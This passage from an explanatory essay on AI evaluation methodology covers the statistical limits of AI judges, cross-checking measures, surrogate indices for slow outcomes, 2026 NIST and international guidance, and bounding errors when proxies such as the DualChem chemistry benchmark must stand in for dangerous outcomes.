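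The translation firm's graders don't meet the theorem's condition. The first agrees with the translators on 74% of drafts and the better one on 92%, while the model succeeds on only 40%. The general limit still applies, at about 1.4 for the first grader and 3.4 for the better one. A judge can therefore save a lot of work when it is much more reliable than the model it grades. In an extension of the theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model can raise the value of expert verdicts up to fourfold.

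The condition a ≤ b is most natural when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Sometimes judging is much easier, as when a program can check a proposed timetable for clashes. The theorem also covers only unbiased methods that don't model how difficulty varies from question to question. A developer willing to accept some bias might do better, but would have to show that the bias was small.

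The measured gains were usually smaller than the theorem allows. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain for several judges on MMLU and MT-Bench. With right-or-wrong verdicts, it stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The gains grew when judges gave probabilities instead, and one judge slightly exceeded a factor of two on a model only 5% less accurate than itself. These models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on when a model was made, and newer judges are likely to be judging newer models.

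Developers often quote agreement rates in defence of a judge, but these rates give little assurance that the judge ranks models correctly. A judge that agrees with the truth at a rate r can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 1 − r. Its verdicts alone are therefore certain to rank two models correctly only if the models' true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). This is 30 points at 85% agreement and 2 points even at 99%, which can be more than the gap between leading models.

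A judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and all of them get right every question the judge gets right, plus some that it gets wrong. Each extra correct answer differs from the judge's, so the judge marks it wrong, and the best model receives the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues found less extreme distortions when they ranked the ten best models on MMLU using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on that test.

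### Measures that fail in different ways

A second AI grader is the easiest measure to add, but it may miss the same errors as the first. The translation firm would learn more from a simple program that checks whether every number and unit in the draft matches the original. The program can't judge style, but its results don't depend on how fluent the draft is. Records of customers who telephone for help would provide a third measure. When the grader passes a draft but the program finds that 50 mm has become 50 cm, a translator should check the draft.

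Checking cases where the measures disagree is useful for finding faults, but the firm has to keep those cases separate from its random sample. If it included them all in the calibration, it would overestimate how often the grader is wrong.

Errors can also enter before anyone judges the output. In many tests of AI agents, one language model simulates the customer and another scores the conversation. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study in which agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Agents did worse with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones. Even perfect agreement between two judges who read the same simulated conversation can't correct for the customer's unrealistic behaviour.

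William Caban's paper proposes multiplying the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the judges. If these stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the useful signal, 42% remains. Caban presents this as a heuristic, and errors can cancel as well as build up. The paper's suggested minimums for chance-corrected agreement are more useful in practice: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 when a score decides whether a system may be released.

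Outsiders can compare measures only if developers publish more than a total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing each question, the model's answer, the test conditions and the individual score. Its authors have assembled more than 10.7 million such answers from 444 models. With these records, a researcher can re-mark a random sample by hand and calculate a correction without rerunning the model. Developers may train on published questions, but the paper considers this problem manageable. A testing body that needs to keep its questions secret could instead give auditors private access.

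### Surrogate indices for slow outcomes

Random checks don't help when the true outcome is years away. A translator can judge a draft today, but a school that tries an AI tutor may have to wait a year for the exam. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed a method for such cases, the *surrogate index*, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-term measures and background characteristics.

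The school first looks at past pupils, for whom it has early results and final exam marks. It might find that

expected exam mark = 20 + 0.5 × quiz score + 2 × weeks of regular study.

It then assigns the tutor at random to half of this year's pupils. Suppose that after two months these pupils score 6 points higher on quizzes than the others and have studied regularly for one week more than them. Ten months before the exam, the index predicts a gain of 0.5 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 5 exam marks.

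*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this calculation. Assignment to the tutor must be unrelated to how pupils would have done anyway, which randomisation ensures. All of the tutor's effect on the exam must come through the early measures, which is Prentice's main condition applied to a set of markers. The link between early measures and exam marks must be the same for this year's pupils as for past ones.

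The tutor could break the last two. If its hints give away quiz answers, quiz scores will rise without any learning. If past pupils studied without AI, a quiz score of 70 may have meant more for them than it does now. Using several early measures makes it more plausible that they capture the whole effect, but *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this isn't enough. Ambitious pupils may do well on both quizzes and exams, so part of the historical link between the two reflects ambition. If the tutor raises pupils' quiz scores without making them more ambitious, the index will overstate its benefit.

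Companies that run many experiments can check an index of short-term measures by waiting to measure the long-term effects directly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used 1,098 variants that Netflix had tried on its customers. They compared conclusions based on an index from the first 14 days with conclusions based on the effects measured on day 63. The two agreed about 95% of the time, but using the index would have identified only 65% to 79% of the variants that the day-63 results supported launching.

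The two results are compatible because most variants probably had no clear effect, and the index and the direct measure easily agree on those. If 100 of 1,000 variants are worth launching and an index misses 30 of them with no false alarms, it still agrees with the direct measure 97% of the time. Whether 95% agreement is good enough depends on whether the company minds losing good ideas. Day 63 is also fairly soon, and an index may do worse over several years.

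*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested an index for choosing which customers to target over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect on revenue were indistinguishable from those based on the actual 18-month figures. Choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months, without the index, did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach. The same early data were thus more useful once calibrated against the long-term outcome.

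AI developers will often lack the past data this requires. A firm that releases its first AI tutor has no past pupils, and by the time its first pupils' exam marks arrive, it may have replaced the model. It can still use those marks to check the index it relied on, which gives it a better starting point for evaluating the next version.

### Official guidance in 2026

Government bodies have begun to recommend parts of this procedure. The fullest advice is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The paper advises evaluators to decide why they are testing a model before they choose a test, and to define precisely what they want to measure. It also advises them to record whether each benchmark measures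 their target directly, is related to it in theory, or predicts a later outcome.

The document also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score, and so to rely on proxies. It recommends treating automatic grading as a deliberate choice and validating it against human judgements on a representative sample. This sample corresponds to the small random sample in the procedure. However, the advice does not cover the interpretation of results, tests of AI agents, or studies of how much AI helps people, which are often closest to the quantity of concern.

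In the United States, NIST released a draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January and took comments until the end of March. The practices it recommends are voluntary, and NIST accepts that such benchmarks don't suit every evaluation purpose. A companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, followed in February. Its main distinction, summarised in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, is between a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions and its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions they represent.

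The second kind of accuracy, on the wider set of questions like those in the benchmark, has a larger margin of error because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. NIST analysed 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set. A buyer who cares about new questions should treat such a pair as tied. This margin doesn't cover the difference between answering benchmark-style questions and doing a job.

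NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments, starting from their objectives and aiming at real-world effects. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026. This approach fits the first step of the procedure better than a general benchmark does, but organisations that design their own tests may find it hard to compare results with each other.

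Another NIST programme addresses the problem of developers training models on test questions. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that outside experts can submit data from their own fields, and NIST will test models on it without releasing it for training. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety. Keeping the questions secret prevents one important kind of misleading score gain, but it doesn't make a test more relevant.

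### When the proxy has to stay

Some outcomes are too rare to check by sampling. A small A/B test would probably miss a harm to one user in 10,000, for example. Other outcomes appear only after the developer has replaced the model. Direct measurement is hardest when the outcome is dangerous. A government can't wait for a chemical attack to find out whether a model helps people make chemical weapons.

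Officials therefore use proxies such as DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with a centre at NIST. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale also wants to know how much such answers help a novice. Accuracy alone can't measure this, as the biology trials showed, but it may indicate which models deserve a closer look.

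Officials who act on such a score may restrict a harmless model and deprive chemists of a useful tool, but if they wait for proof and the model is dangerous, people may die. It can be reasonable to act on weak evidence when the possible harm is much greater than the harm the precaution would do.

People who distrust the scores can reply that this argument would justify acting on almost any number. If officials must rely on a proxy, they should at least say how wrong it could be. Ordinary statistics can provide part of that estimate. When 300 tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. A service that handles a million similar requests a day could therefore have as many as 10,000 failures a day.

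The judge's errors need a bound as well. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate that an imperfect judge reports:

reported limit = false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × true limit.

Suppose a company will release a chatbot only if fewer than 5% of its answers are unsafe. The company's judge flags 90% of unsafe answers and 10% of safe ones, so if exactly 5% of answers were unsafe, it would flag 10% + 80% × 5%, or 14%, of all answers. If the judge flags 13% of the chatbot's answers, the chatbot seems to pass. But if the company estimated the false alarm rate from only 200 safe answers, the true rate could easily be 6%, which would mean that about 8% of the chatbot's answers are unsafe. The company needs more labelled answers before it can claim that the chatbot meets the limit.

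The error in predicting an attack from a test is much harder to bound, because there are no past cases from which to calculate it. Any precise figure would give false confidence. Officials can instead state the range they consider plausible, explain why, and check whether their decision would differ between its two ends. If they would restrict the model in either case, they don't need a better measure first. If the decision depends on how much the model helps a novice, they can pay for a trial with harmless laboratory tasks, which comes closer to measuring what they are worried about without causing the harm.
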